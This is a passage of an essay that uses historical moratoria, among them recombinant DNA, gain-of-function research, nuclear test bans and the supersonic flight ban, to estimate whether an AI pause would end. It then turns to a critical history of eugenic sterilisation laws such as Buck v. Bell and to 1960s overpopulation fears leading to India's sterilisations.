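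The best example of a pause on something that proved safe began in 1974, when a committee of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls fears of new plagues and irreversible changes to the environment. The halt was voluntary, so the scientists could lift it themselves. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, that the work should go ahead under strict guidelines, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the meeting as recommending a longer moratorium. Either way, the National Institutes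 of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, issued guidelines in mid-1976, so the general halt lasted no more than about two years. Recombinant DNA is now a routine laboratory technique.

The biologists wanted to resume their work, and they largely decided when it was safe to do so. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports the criticism that this let technical experts confine the debate to technical matters, and that people who stand to profit from a technology shouldn't be the only ones to shape it. A pause is unlikely to last too long if the people it restrains can end it, but they might end it too soon.

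People outside a field don't always refuse to allow its research. Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearing on recombinant DNA research on the evening NIH announced its guidelines. A local board then met twice a week through the autumn, and the city threatened a complete ban if it couldn't agree on acceptable rules. In February 1977 the council approved the research under stricter conditions than the federal ones, including regular inspections. The city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

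A second biological moratorium ended and then, in effect, came back. In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments, which give a germ new abilities such as spreading more easily. The pause covered influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The executive branch could lift the pause without Congress, and did so in December 2017, when it had a framework for reviewing proposals. The Biden administration prepared a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes President Trump's order of 5 May, which told officials to revise or replace that policy within 120 days.

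In the meantime the government paused funding again. The White House said the pause would last until officials had developed and implemented "a safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy" (Axios, *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research*, 2025). Officials missed the deadline, and Reason (2025) reported two weeks later that the White House office responsible had not replied to its questions. The policy appeared on 28 July 2026, nearly 15 months after the order, and bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

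Officials met the condition for ending the pause by making the ban on funding permanent. That policy may well be right, since experts still disagree about whether the research is worth the danger. But the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would also end once officials had written rules, and that condition doesn't guarantee that the rules would let anyone resume.

### Moratoria that lasted

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but each remained free to resume. The Soviet Union did so in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with no end date. Any party can withdraw on three months' notice, but none has. France and China didn't sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

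The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is a better example of how rivalry affects a ban than of a ban outlasting its reasons, because fallout is as harmful now as it was then. An earlier voluntary halt collapsed when one side thought it had more to gain by testing. The treaty did better, partly because it allowed underground tests, so governments could obey it and still develop new weapons. A ban on superintelligence that let people keep using existing AI would also offer a substitute, but probably a much less satisfying one for a government that expected superintelligence to win wars.

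Human cloning is a harder case to interpret. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of human babies. Their legislatures could lift these bans at any time but have shown almost no interest. Cloned animals often die young or before birth, which is a good reason for caution, but many people would object to cloning even if it were perfectly safe. If enough voters came to object to superintelligence in the same way, a pause that began because it was dangerous could continue after engineers had made it safe.

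Australia shows that a legislature can lift part of a ban. Its 2002 law forbade cloning human embryos for any purpose but required an independent review within a few years. The reviewers recommended allowing it for medical research. Parliament agreed in 2006 but kept the ban on cloning babies. Without the required review, a politician would have had to raise an unpopular subject voluntarily.

Rules on germline editing, which changes the genes a child will pass on to its own children, have moved much less. Since 2015 the US Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the drug regulator from considering trials that would create such children. The ban expires with each law, but Congress has repeatedly renewed it. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. He went to prison, and his experiment seems to have strengthened support for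 restrictions. A ban can survive a rival breaking it, at least when nobody gains much by copying him.

Civil supersonic flight is probably the nearest of these cases to a ban that outlived its reasons. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States because of the noise of sonic booms. Either the agency or Congress could have changed the rule on its own, but it was still in place 52 years later, when President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it in June 2025. The booms were a real nuisance then, but the rule limited speed instead of noise, so a manufacturer that built a quiet supersonic aircraft still couldn't sell it for supersonic flights across the country. Companies therefore had much less reason to find out whether one was possible. A pause on AI could have the same effect if it stopped the work that might show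 when to end it.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government took the country's oldest nuclear reactors out of service for three months. They never restarted, and Germany closed its last reactor in 2023. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay from 2023, cites this to show how a temporary AI pause could become permanent. But Germany had planned to abandon nuclear power even before the accident, and its government had only recently postponed the closures. The three-month halt may have hastened a policy that many Germans already wanted.

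### Laws with an end date

A sunset clause makes a law expire if legislators do nothing, but it doesn't guarantee that they will let it expire. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, gave the government broad surveillance powers. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly, then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It renewed the other two several times, along with a related power from 2004. All three lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after the original Act, when the House and the Senate failed to agree on another renewal.

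Congress also put a ten-year limit on its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic rifles and large magazines. It let the ban expire in September 2004, which didn't require a majority to vote for more powerful guns, as a repeal would have.

The gun ban is a closer comparison to an AI pause than the PATRIOT Act is. The PATRIOT Act gave powers to agencies that wanted to keep them, and few companies or voters had a strong interest in taking them away. The gun ban restricted manufacturers and owners, who badly wanted it to end. AI companies are much richer than gun manufacturers and would want a pause to end at least as much. But a new agency that ran the pause might argue for its own survival, as the surveillance agencies did.

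### Estimating the chance that a pause never ends

About half of these restrictions ended and about half became permanent or lasted for decades, depending on how one counts. That doesn't establish that *q* is 0.5. Even if a random sample of eight comparable pauses included four that never ended, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for *q* would run from about 0.16 to 0.84. That range includes the example's threshold of 0.625, so the count wouldn't be enough to decide whether to pause or release.

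These cases are also far from a random sample. People remember Asilomar because it seemed to work and the German reactors because they never restarted, while a six-month halt that ended on time may be recorded only in an agency's files. Some of the cases were bans from the start rather than pauses. Several concern activities that are still dangerous or that many people think wrong, so they are weak evidence of whether a pause on something safe would be lifted. Recombinant DNA and supersonic flight are the closest tests of that, and they had opposite outcomes.

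*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* estimates a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society will legally delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed expiry date. That isn't quite *q* either. The estimate allows for the possibility that nobody imposes a pause at all, so the chance that an existing pause would last that long should be higher. But it also counts a delay of eleven years, which would be much better than one that never ends.

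The cases are more useful for showing what *q* depends on: whether evidence can answer the objection to the technology, whether anyone powerful wants the restriction to end, and what happens if nobody acts. A legislature can most easily change the last of these. The supersonic rule stayed in force because nobody repealed it, whereas the gun ban expired when it wasn't renewed. If an AI pause expired unless Congress voted to extend it, the size and wealth of the industry would make a permanent pause fairly unlikely. If the pause lasted until a department had finished its rules, the gain-of-function case suggests that a permanent pause would be much more likely.

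But companies that can end a mistaken pause may also be able to end a justified one. Suppose that, in the invented example, an unsafe system gets through after the pause with probability *w*, because its developer has persuaded legislators or passed a weak test. The pause is then worth

80(1 − *q*) − 60*w* − 10.

If *q* is 0.2 and *w* is 0.5, that comes to 24, hardly better than the 20 from releasing the system at once. Adding an expiry date lowers *q* but raises *w* if the date arrives before anyone can tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

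## How laws and courts approved eugenic sterilisation

Between 1907 and the 1970s, American officials sterilised 60,000 to 70,000 people, most of them patients in state institutions. Elected legislatures passed the laws that allowed this, doctors recommended them, and the US Supreme Court approved them in 1927. The laws' stated purpose was to protect the public. The institutions' minutes and the lawyers' letters survive, so it is unusually easy to check whether officials kept to that purpose.

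The laws were based on eugenics, the attempt to shape human evolution by controlling who has children. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, and Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907. According to Clio's *1907 Indiana Eugenics Law*, most of Indiana's sterilisations took place at one school for "feeble-minded" children, a label doctors then applied to almost any kind of low intelligence.

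### What supporters hoped to achieve

Eugenicists justified sterilisation mainly by heredity. They believed that parents passed on mental illness, epilepsy, low intelligence and even a tendency to poverty in much the same way as pea plants pass on their colour. In 1922 Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office in New York published a model law for states to copy, which is reproduced in full in Wellerstein, *Harry Laughlin's "Model Eugenical Sterilization Law"*. Laughlin insisted that the state's motive was purely eugenic and that the operation was not a punishment. Under the model law, a State Eugenicist would investigate people inside and outside institutions and ask a court to order the operation. Anyone facing sterilisation could have a jury of six and, if necessary, a lawyer at public expense.

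The ten "socially inadequate classes" in Laughlin's law included the blind, the deaf, orphans, tramps and paupers. The law would also have covered a healthy person if at least half her possible children would carry a gene for a condition that Laughlin thought was hereditary. Suppose that one person in a hundred has a condition that appears only in people who inherit a certain gene from both parents. If *q* is the gene's frequency, then *q*² = 0.01 and *q* = 0.1, so 2*q*(1 − *q*), or 18 per cent, of people are healthy carriers. Since a carrier passes the gene to half her children on average, this one condition would have made nearly a fifth of the population liable to sterilisation.

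Sterilising only the people who visibly had the condition would have achieved much less. If none of them had children, the gene's frequency would fall from *q* to *q*/(1 + *nq*) after *n* generations. After two generations 69 people in 10,000 would still have the condition, compared with 100 at the start, and reducing the number to 10 would take about 22 generations, or more than 500 years. *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985) reports that a Virginia state board proposed in 1915 to eradicate feeble-mindedness within two generations. The geneticist Reginald Punnett published calculations of this kind in 1917. Eugenicists could argue that the 17 per cent fall in the first generation was still worth having, but even that figure is generous to them, because no single gene explains low intelligence in general.

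Their other arguments relied less on genetics. Albert Priddy, the superintendent of Virginia's State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded, warned in his first reports that the state could not afford to look after its growing number of "defectives". He also blamed inherited defects for crime, prostitution and drunkenness, so he thought sterilisation would protect society as well as save money. He and his allies also argued that the operation would be good for the patient, who could then leave the institution and earn her own living.

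That last argument has some merit, because if a state is determined to confine a woman for 30 years just to stop her having children, sterilising and releasing her might be milder. But the state itself had created the threat of confinement, so it deserved no credit for offering a milder alternative.

### Virginia's hearing and appeals

By 1924 courts in several states had struck down sterilisation laws, some because they gave patients no proper hearing and others because they applied only to people in institutions. Aubrey Strode, a lawyer and former state senator, drafted Virginia's law with these defeats in mind. The state was short of money, and its governor had recently told the hospitals to economise. The bill passed with only two votes against it.

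Encyclopedia Virginia's *Chapter 46B of the Code of Virginia § 1095h–m* (1924) sets out the procedure. The superintendent first had to present a sworn petition to the institution's board of directors and give the patient at least 30 days' notice. If she had no guardian, a court would appoint one and set his fee, up to $25. She could attend the hearing and have a lawyer. The board then had to find four things before it could order the operation:

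1. The patient was insane, "feeble-minded" or epileptic, or came under one of two similar labels.
2. By the laws of heredity, she would probably have "socially inadequate" children with the same affliction.
3. The operation would not damage her general health.
4. It would benefit both her and society.

The operation could not take place for another 30 days, during which she could appeal to a county court. She could then ask Virginia's highest court to hear the case, and the surgeon could not operate while an appeal was pending. Officials who followed the procedure were immune from lawsuits and prosecution.

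On paper, the law met several of the conditions that human rights lawyers later set for restricting rights. It was public, it had a stated aim, and a court could overturn the board's decision. But the directors who heard the petition ran the institution that sought the operation, and the law assumed that the relevant defects were hereditary.

### The arranged case against Carrie Buck

Priddy had been sterilising patients since 1916, well before the law clearly allowed it. They included Willie Mallory and one of her daughters. Police had arrested Mallory at her Richmond home while her husband was at work. She later testified that a doctor asked whether she could tie her shoes and whether she could tell if there was salt in the bread. He seemed unable to find grounds for committing her until a probation officer suggested writing that she was "unable to control her nerves".

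When Mallory's husband wrote demanding the release of another daughter, Priddy threatened to have him arrested. A court freed the girl in 1918, before Priddy operated on her. Mallory also sued Priddy for $5,000. Priddy won by claiming that her operation had been medically necessary, though the judge reportedly told him not to sterilise anyone else until the law changed. Priddy went on operating, but now recorded an unexplained "pelvic disease" each time.

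After the 1924 law took effect, Priddy brought 18 petitions to the Colony's board, which approved them all at one hearing. He then proposed a test case before any sterilisations were carried out. They chose Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old who had recently given birth outside marriage, and the board had her guardian hire a lawyer to appeal for her.

The guardian hired Irving Whitehead, a childhood friend of Strode, the Colony's lawyer. Whitehead had been a director of the Colony and had regularly proposed that the board approve Priddy's sterilisations. The Colony had opened a building named after him two months before Buck arrived. It also paid his fees of more than $1,000.

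At the trial in November 1924, Strode called doctors, a eugenics researcher and local witnesses. Seven of the eleven witnesses had never met Buck or would not give an opinion on her mental condition. Laughlin, the author of the model law, had not examined Buck and based his written evidence about her heredity on facts that Priddy had sent him. Whitehead called no witnesses and hardly challenged Strode's. For the appeal, Strode wrote a 44-page brief and Whitehead an eight-page one. After finishing in the Virginia courts, the two men appeared together before the Colony's board and advised that the case was "in admirable shape" to go to the Supreme Court.

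A lawyer who cared about winning could have found plenty of evidence in Buck's favour. Her school had promoted her to the sixth grade, and a teacher had described her behaviour and lessons as very good. She had sung in church choirs. Priddy treated her pregnancy as proof of immorality, but more than 50 years later she said that her foster mother's nephew had raped her. If her account is true, it would explain why her foster parents were so eager to send her away. The evidence against her daughter Vivian was a social worker's impression that she was "not quite normal" at seven months old. Vivian later made her school's honour roll, before dying of an infectious disease at the age of eight.

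Lombardo concludes that Whitehead, Buck's lawyer, lost on purpose, and the minutes make this hard to doubt. An honest defence might not have saved Buck, because the Supreme Court ruled against her eight to one and was very willing to trust legislators, but Whitehead had made sure that the justices had no reason to distrust them.

John Bell, who had succeeded Priddy as superintendent, sterilised Buck on 19 October 1927. A month later the Colony's board considered a petition to sterilise her younger sister, Doris. Doctors told Doris that they were operating on her appendix. She married, tried for years to have children, and did not learn the truth until about half a century later.

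### From vaccination to sterilisation

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). He described Virginia's procedure approvingly and found that everyone had followed it scrupulously. He then accepted the state's facts, since the legislature and the lower court had both endorsed them and he could not say as a matter of law that they were false. He concluded that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Priddy had not called any of the Bucks an imbecile. He had classed Carrie as a "middle-grade moron", a technical term for a less severe disability.

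Holmes gave two arguments for the state's power to sterilise her. The first was that the nation sometimes asks its best citizens to give their lives, so it may ask a smaller sacrifice of people who are already a burden on it. The political scientist Walter Berns objected that any tyrant could use this reasoning to demand anything short of death (Berns, *Buck v. Bell: Due Process of Law?*, 1953). He added that free governments recognise some evils as worse than death. A smaller harm also needs its own justification. An army's power to order a soldier to hold a bridge under fire does not entitle it to cut off his hand to save money.

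Holmes's second argument relied on *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, the 1905 ruling that upheld a fine for refusing vaccination. He said its principle was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". This is true only if the principle allows any intrusion on the body that serves the public welfare, which would also allow taking a kidney from every inmate. The principle in *Jacobson* was narrower, because the city was defending itself against an epidemic and Justice Harlan had said that courts should stop measures with no real connection to public health.

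Sterilising Buck differed from vaccinating Jacobson in almost every important way. An unvaccinated man could infect his neighbours within weeks, whereas Buck endangered nobody. Her having children would supposedly harm taxpayers, who might have to support them, and the children themselves, who would otherwise never have existed and so could hardly be called victims. Doctors also had a century of experience with smallpox vaccine, while the evidence that feeble-mindedness was inherited came largely from family histories collected by people who already believed it was. Jacobson could refuse vaccination by paying a $5 fine, but Buck could not refuse the operation, which permanently removed her ability to have children.

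Vaccination also applied to the whole city, including the officials who ordered it, which gave them a reason not to make it dangerous or humiliating. No legislator expected to be sterilised under Virginia's law. Holmes dismissed the complaint about inequality as the usual last resort of constitutional lawyers. He replied that sterilised patients could go home and make room for others, so the state would gradually come nearer to treating everyone alike. This reasoning was peculiar because it proposed to reduce the inequality by sterilising more people.

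Holmes has one good defence. *Jacobson* had allowed legislators to choose between conflicting medical opinions, and he applied the same deference to theories of heredity. If that was a mistake, Harlan deserves some of the blame. Still, the more a measure takes from someone, the better the evidence for it should be, and Holmes asked for no more evidence about an irreversible operation than Harlan had about a vaccine. Whitehead pointed out the difference between vaccination and permanent mutilation only after he had lost, in a request for a rehearing that the Court refused.

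According to Cohen's *Imbeciles*, Laughlin announced that the ruling had ended the "experimental period" of eugenic sterilisation, although he had already declared that period over in 1922, before the Court ruled. In the ten years after the ruling, twenty states passed sterilisation laws, many of them modelled on Virginia's.

### Dictatorships and democracies

Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* counts 31 American states with sterilisation programmes and almost 70,000 people sterilised, about 20,000 of them in California. Lombardo counts at least 32 states, and more than 8,300 people sterilised in Virginia from 1927 to 1972. The totals differ partly because historians count different years and rely on incomplete records.

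Germany sterilised far more people than the United States in much less time. The Nazi government's law of July 1933 covered nine supposedly hereditary conditions, and Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2021) reports that doctors could be fined for failing to report patients who had them. As many as 400,000 people were sterilised, around 1 per cent of Germans of childbearing age. Germany averaged roughly 33,000 sterilisations a year over 12 years, compared with about 1,000 a year over seven decades in the United States.

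Germany had safeguards too. A special court of one judge and two doctors heard each case, and the patient could appeal to a higher court. In their first full year, these courts ordered sterilisation in about nine in ten of the cases they decided. Ekland-Olson describes the German law as a close approximation of the American ones. The University of Heidelberg gave Laughlin an honorary degree in 1936, and some Americans admired the German programme. Cardinal News reports that Joseph DeJarnette, a hospital superintendent who had testified against Buck, told Virginia's legislators in 1934 that "the Germans are beating us at our own game".

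Under freely elected governments, Sweden passed its first sterilisation law in 1934 and kept a programme going until 1975. Surgeons sterilised about 63,000 people, more than nine in ten of them women. Many had signed an application. Some of them wanted the operation, but others signed because officials would not otherwise allow them an abortion or discharge them from an institution. The total therefore includes cases ranging from free choice to force, and historians can't determine exactly how many were voluntary.

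Japan passed its Eugenic Protection Law in 1948, after adopting a democratic constitution, and kept it until 1996. Doctors sterilised about 25,000 people on eugenic grounds, some 16,500 of them without consent. Official guidance in 1953 allowed doctors to restrain, anaesthetise or deceive patients who resisted.

Britain, where Galton had invented eugenics, never passed a eugenic sterilisation law. *The sterilisation-seekers* (McGuire and Aylward, 2026) reports that the House of Commons rejected a sterilisation bill in 1931 by 167 votes to 89. Labour members cast 130 of the votes against it because they thought it was aimed at the working class. The people most likely to be sterilised had representatives taking part in the decision, unlike the patients in Priddy's Colony.

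Some disabled people wanted to be sterilised. In December 1930 a working man near Stoke-on-Trent, whom McGuire and Aylward call Mr H, wrote to Britain's Eugenics Society to ask for the operation. He had been born with deformed hands and feet, and doctors had assured him that his children would not inherit the condition. His first five daughters did not, but the sixth did. The Society was campaigning for voluntary sterilisation, a campaign that *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) also examines. Mr H's request is a good reason to let adults choose the operation, but no reason to force it on anyone else. A voluntary policy might have helped some of the people whom the compulsory laws claimed to help.

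However, consent needs careful checking because, as Rowlands points out, some sterilisation laws accepted the consent of a third party. A parent ashamed of a daughter's pregnancy, or a guardian who wanted to please an institution, could agree on her behalf, and the operation would count as consensual in the official statistics.

### How officials misused the power

The categories were so loose that they could be applied to almost anyone whom respectable people disliked. In Virginia, a woman could be classed as feeble-minded for having a child outside marriage, and the child would then be treated as evidence that the defect was hereditary. Aeon's *Eugenics today* (2018) describes Leilani Muir, who entered a Canadian institution for "mental defectives" at 11 although she had no mental defect. Alberta's eugenics board approved her sterilisation when she was 13, and a surgeon operated when she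 was 14. She found out as an adult, when she and her husband were trying to have a baby.

A philosophy professor chaired that board for more than 30 years, and it approved about 99 per cent of the cases it considered. Muir's case suggests that this was because the board did not examine cases closely, rather than because institutions sent it only strong ones. In Virginia, the Colony's guardian, Robert Shelton, sometimes represented as many as 25 patients at one hearing. He was the only guardian the Colony used for at least ten years, and the work took so little effort that he agreed to take less than the legal fee.

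Patients had little chance to make up for these failures themselves. When Strode asked Carrie Buck at her hearing whether she had anything to say, she said no and added, "it is up to my people". Her mother was an inmate of the same Colony, her foster parents had sent her there, and her lawyer sided with the Colony. Many patients could not read the petitions against them or pay for advice. Wealthy families could usually care for a disabled child at home, where the Virginia law did not apply.

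The experts were judging their own theory. Laughlin wrote the model law, helped to promote laws based on it, and then gave evidence that Buck fell under one of them. Priddy recommended patients for sterilisation, and Whitehead, as a director, approved them. Other scientists had doubts. Whitehead could have called some of them at the trial but did not, and he later told the Supreme Court himself that competent authorities all over the country disputed the benefits of sterilisation.

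The Colony also had practical reasons to keep sterilising patients. Sterilisation let it discharge them, which saved money, and place young women in private homes as domestic servants without worrying that they would return pregnant. Buck went to such a home, but the Colony kept control over her and could have brought her back if anyone complained about her behaviour. By 1933 the Colony was describing sterilisation as its most important function.

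These officials sometimes went beyond the purpose of the power, as when Priddy invented medical reasons before the law allowed eugenic ones. Mostly they didn't need to, because a power to sterilise people whenever it would promote the welfare of society has very few limits. Vaccination has a more definite purpose, since anyone can check whether there is smallpox in the city and whether cases have fallen.

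### The chicken thief

The Supreme Court first objected to a eugenic law 15 years after Buck's case. Oklahoma allowed its courts to sterilise anyone convicted three times of felonies "involving moral turpitude", with exceptions for embezzlement, tax offences, breaches of the liquor laws and political crimes. Jack Skinner had one conviction for stealing chickens and two for armed robbery. The jury only had to decide whether a vasectomy would damage his general health, not whether his criminal tendencies were hereditary.

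In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's law on sterilising repeat offenders because it treated similar criminals differently. A clerk who repeatedly took more than $20 from his employer's till was exempt, but a stranger who repeatedly stole the same amount could be sterilised. Justice William Douglas, writing for the Court, saw no reason to think that thieves passed on criminal traits and embezzlers didn't. He called marriage and procreation basic civil rights and wrote that there was "no redemption for the individual whom the law touches".

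But Douglas expressly declined to reconsider how far a state's police power extends. Chief Justice Harlan Stone would instead have decided the case on the ground that Skinner had no chance to show that his tendencies were not hereditary, but he still cited Buck's case as good law. A state that drew its categories more evenly and offered the right kind of hearing could therefore go on sterilising people. Virginia already offered a hearing, and it kept sterilising people for another 30 years.

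*Skinner* helped in the long run, because later courts treated procreation as a fundamental right and demanded strong reasons for interfering with it. The ruling also made it much harder for states to sterilise criminals, but it changed very little for patients in institutions, who were the great majority of those at risk.

### Repeal, apology and compensation

Virginia repealed its law in 1974, although some wording about hereditary mental illness stayed in the state code until 1981. When former patients sued, a federal court refused to reconsider whether the old law had been constitutional, because the Supreme Court had upheld it. The patients settled in 1985 for a publicity campaign and a telephone line people could ring to find out whether the state had sterilised them. They got no money for operations to reverse the sterilisations, and the state did not have to contact the patients it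 knew about. The governor apologised in 2002. In 2015, 32 years after Carrie Buck died, Virginia began offering $25,000 to each surviving victim.

Indiana's legislature expressed regret in 2007, a century after the first sterilisation law. North Carolina, whose programme lasted until 1977, became the first state to approve compensation in 2013.

The table shows how long victims waited, counting both from the year their legislature first adopted a sterilisation law and from the year the law ended. For Germany, the second count starts in the year the operations stopped.

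| Place | Law adopted | Ended | First state compensation | Years from adoption | Years from end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 1924 | 1974 | 2015 | 91 | 41 |
| Germany | 1933 | 1945 | 1980 | 47 | 35 |
| Sweden | 1934 | 1975 | 1999 | 65 | 24 |
| Japan | 1948 | 1996 | 2019 | 71 | 23 |

Germany's sterilisation programme ended quickly when it lost the war, but the victims waited decades for recognition. West German officials long argued that the sterilisation law was not a specifically Nazi injustice, partly because democracies had passed similar ones. In 1961 a parliamentary committee took expert advice on compensation from psychiatrists including Werner Villinger, who had sat on the sterilisation courts. In 1980 the government offered a single payment of 5,000 marks. Parliament annulled the courts' orders in 1998, 65 years after the law that created the courts.

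Sweden moved faster once the public was paying attention. Historians had already written about the programme, but a series of newspaper articles in 1997 caused an international scandal, and within two years parliament had approved payments of 175,000 kronor. But Sweden still required people to be sterilised before they could legally change sex until 2013, and it did not approve compensation for them until 2018.

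Japan first offered victims 3.2 million yen each, about $29,000, in 2019. Many thought this was too little and continued to sue, but they faced a rule that extinguished claims after 20 years. Someone sterilised in 1957 would have had to sue by 1977, when the law was still in force and the government considered it proper.

On 3 July 2024 Japan's Supreme Court decided five appeals together. It held that the sterilisation law had violated the constitution's protection of individual dignity, according to JURIST's *Japan top court finds forced sterilisation law unconstitutional* (2024). It also refused to let the government rely on the 20-year time limit, as VOA's *Japan's top court rules forced sterilization law unconstitutional* (2024) reports. The court's English summary, *Case seeking state redress*, describes the government's use of the limit as an abuse of rights. The ruling came 76 years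 after parliament passed the law and 28 years after it repealed it. One of the winning plaintiffs, who goes by Saburo Kita, was 14 when doctors sterilised him and 81 when he won.

On the day of the ruling, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida discussed relief for all victims as well as the plaintiffs ("The World and japan" Database's *Press Conference by Prime Minister Kishida Regarding the Ruling on a Lawsuit*, 2024). That October, Parliament passed a new law providing 15 million yen for each person sterilised and 5 million for a spouse. It took effect in January 2025. By then most victims had died, though in some cases their families could claim.

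The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, went further than most national apologies by listing enforced sterilisation as both a war crime and a crime against humanity. Prosecutors must show that the victim lost the ability to reproduce, without a medical reason and without genuine consent. The court's definition excludes birth control whose effects are not permanent in practice, so irreversibility is part of the crime. For a crime against humanity, the operation must also form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The treaty does not apply to acts before it came into force in 2002, so no one could be prosecuted under it for running the older programmes.

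The United States has not joined the treaty, and its Supreme Court has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*. The Center for Genetics and Society's *It's Time to End Forced Sterilization* cites a 2022 finding that 31 states and Washington, D.C., still allow the forced sterilisation of disabled people. These laws generally require a judge to consider the individual's own interests, and supporters would say this makes them quite different from Virginia's old law. But the old law also required a board to find that the operation would promote the patient's welfare, and the board made that finding about Carrie Buck.

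## How fear of overpopulation led to mass sterilisation in India

Eugenicists wanted to control who had children. In the 1960s, other scientists came to believe that almost everybody was having too many children and that hundreds of millions of people would starve as a result. This was a better argument for compulsion than the eugenic one, because mass starvation would be a grave harm and anyone could check later whether it had happened. India's government acted on a similar fear. Its officials reported 10.7 million sterilisations in two years, more than 150 times the American total over seven decades.

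### A forecast with dates

The best-known warning came from a Stanford biologist who until then had mostly studied butterflies. Paul Ehrlich (1968), in *The Population Bomb*, argued that food production could no longer keep up with births. The book sold more than two million copies, and he appeared on *The Tonight Show* over 20 times, according to The Conversation. Several of his predictions were precise enough to test:

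1. Hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes anyone began.
2. At least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of that decade.
3. Nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.
4. India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980.

The first prediction uses the original edition's wording, as quoted in a 1969 review in Fifth Estate's *Earth Read-Out*. By the 1971 revision, Ehrlich had extended the period to the 1970s and 1980s. The fourth comes from a quotation in the book's description on PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site.

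Ehrlich's reasoning began with compound growth. If a country has 30 births and 10 deaths a year for every thousand people, its population grows by 2 per cent a year and doubles in about 35 years. The populations of many poor countries were doubling in 25 years. Such a country has to double its food, roads, electricity, doctors and teachers in that time just to stay as poor as it was. He also calculated that 900 years of growth at the world's then-current rate would leave about 100 people on every square yard of the Earth's surface, so growth had to stop eventually, through either fewer births or more deaths. That conclusion is undeniable, but the calculation doesn't show whether the limit is ten years away or two hundred.

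Paul Ehrlich hoped that people would choose smaller families, but wanted population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". He supported sterilising every man in India with three or more children, and thought the United States should have sent helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors to help. He called this "coercion in a good cause", in a passage quoted in *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

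His strongest argument is that waiting makes the problem worse. If a country's population doubles every 25 years, a government that spends ten years finding out whether persuasion works will end up with about 32 per cent more people to feed, many of them children who will soon have children of their own. If the famine is certain and persuasion is slow, more people may die under a gentle policy than under a harsh one.

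### Hardin's pasture

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made an argument that didn't depend on when famine would come. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, published in the journal *Science* in December 1968, he described a pasture open to everyone. Suppose ten herdsmen share it, and an extra cow earns its owner 100 units but does 300 units of damage to the grass, a loss all ten share equally. The owner gains 100 and loses only 30, so he adds the cow. If all ten do the same, each gains 100 and loses 300.

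Hardin thought parents were in the same position. In a society that feeds and educates every child, a couple with eight children passes much of the cost on to other people. He didn't think appeals to conscience would help. People who listened would have fewer children than those who didn't, so if the tendency to listen ran in families, fewer people in each generation would have it. His solution was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of the people affected. Taxes work like this. Hardly anyone enjoys paying them, but most people accept them if everyone else has to pay too.

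The harm principle doesn't rule out such compulsion. Mill himself wrote in *On Liberty* that the state may legitimately forbid couples to marry unless they can support a family. He thought that having a child in an overcrowded country could injure other people by lowering wages. Hardin also requires that people agree to the compulsion, which gives it a democratic basis that Ehrlich's argument lacks.

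But a cow costs its owner much less than a child costs its parents, who pay for most of the child's food and housing and often give up work to look after it. When those costs rise, people tend to have smaller families without anyone forcing them to. Ehrlich described this in rich countries, where industrialisation had made children expensive and parents "just wanted to have fewer children", but he saw no sign of it in poor ones.

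Herdsmen are also better at managing pastures than Hardin assumed. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented villages in Switzerland and Japan that had looked after shared land for centuries by making their own rules and fining people who broke them. This is still mutual coercion, but the people who make the rules have to live under them. A villager fined for grazing too many cows can also keep cows again next year, so agreeing to fines is very different from agreeing that anyone who breaks the rules may be sterilised.

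### What happened to famine and fertility

Ehrlich was roughly right about how many people there would be, but wrong about what would happen to them. The world had about 3.5 billion people in 1968 and passed 7 billion in 2011, so the population doubled in 43 years instead of 35.

Famines killed several million people in the 1970s, far fewer than the hundreds of millions Ehrlich had predicted. Two of the worst were in Bangladesh in 1974 and in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974 than in the years around it, but floods had left many labourers without work while the price of rice soared. In Cambodia the regime caused the famine. Ehrlich's figure of ten million deaths a year looks less absurd if it includes the many children who died of infections because they were malnourished. But he also predicted that the world's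 death rate would rise, and it fell from around 13 per thousand people in the late 1960s to around 10 in the early 1980s.

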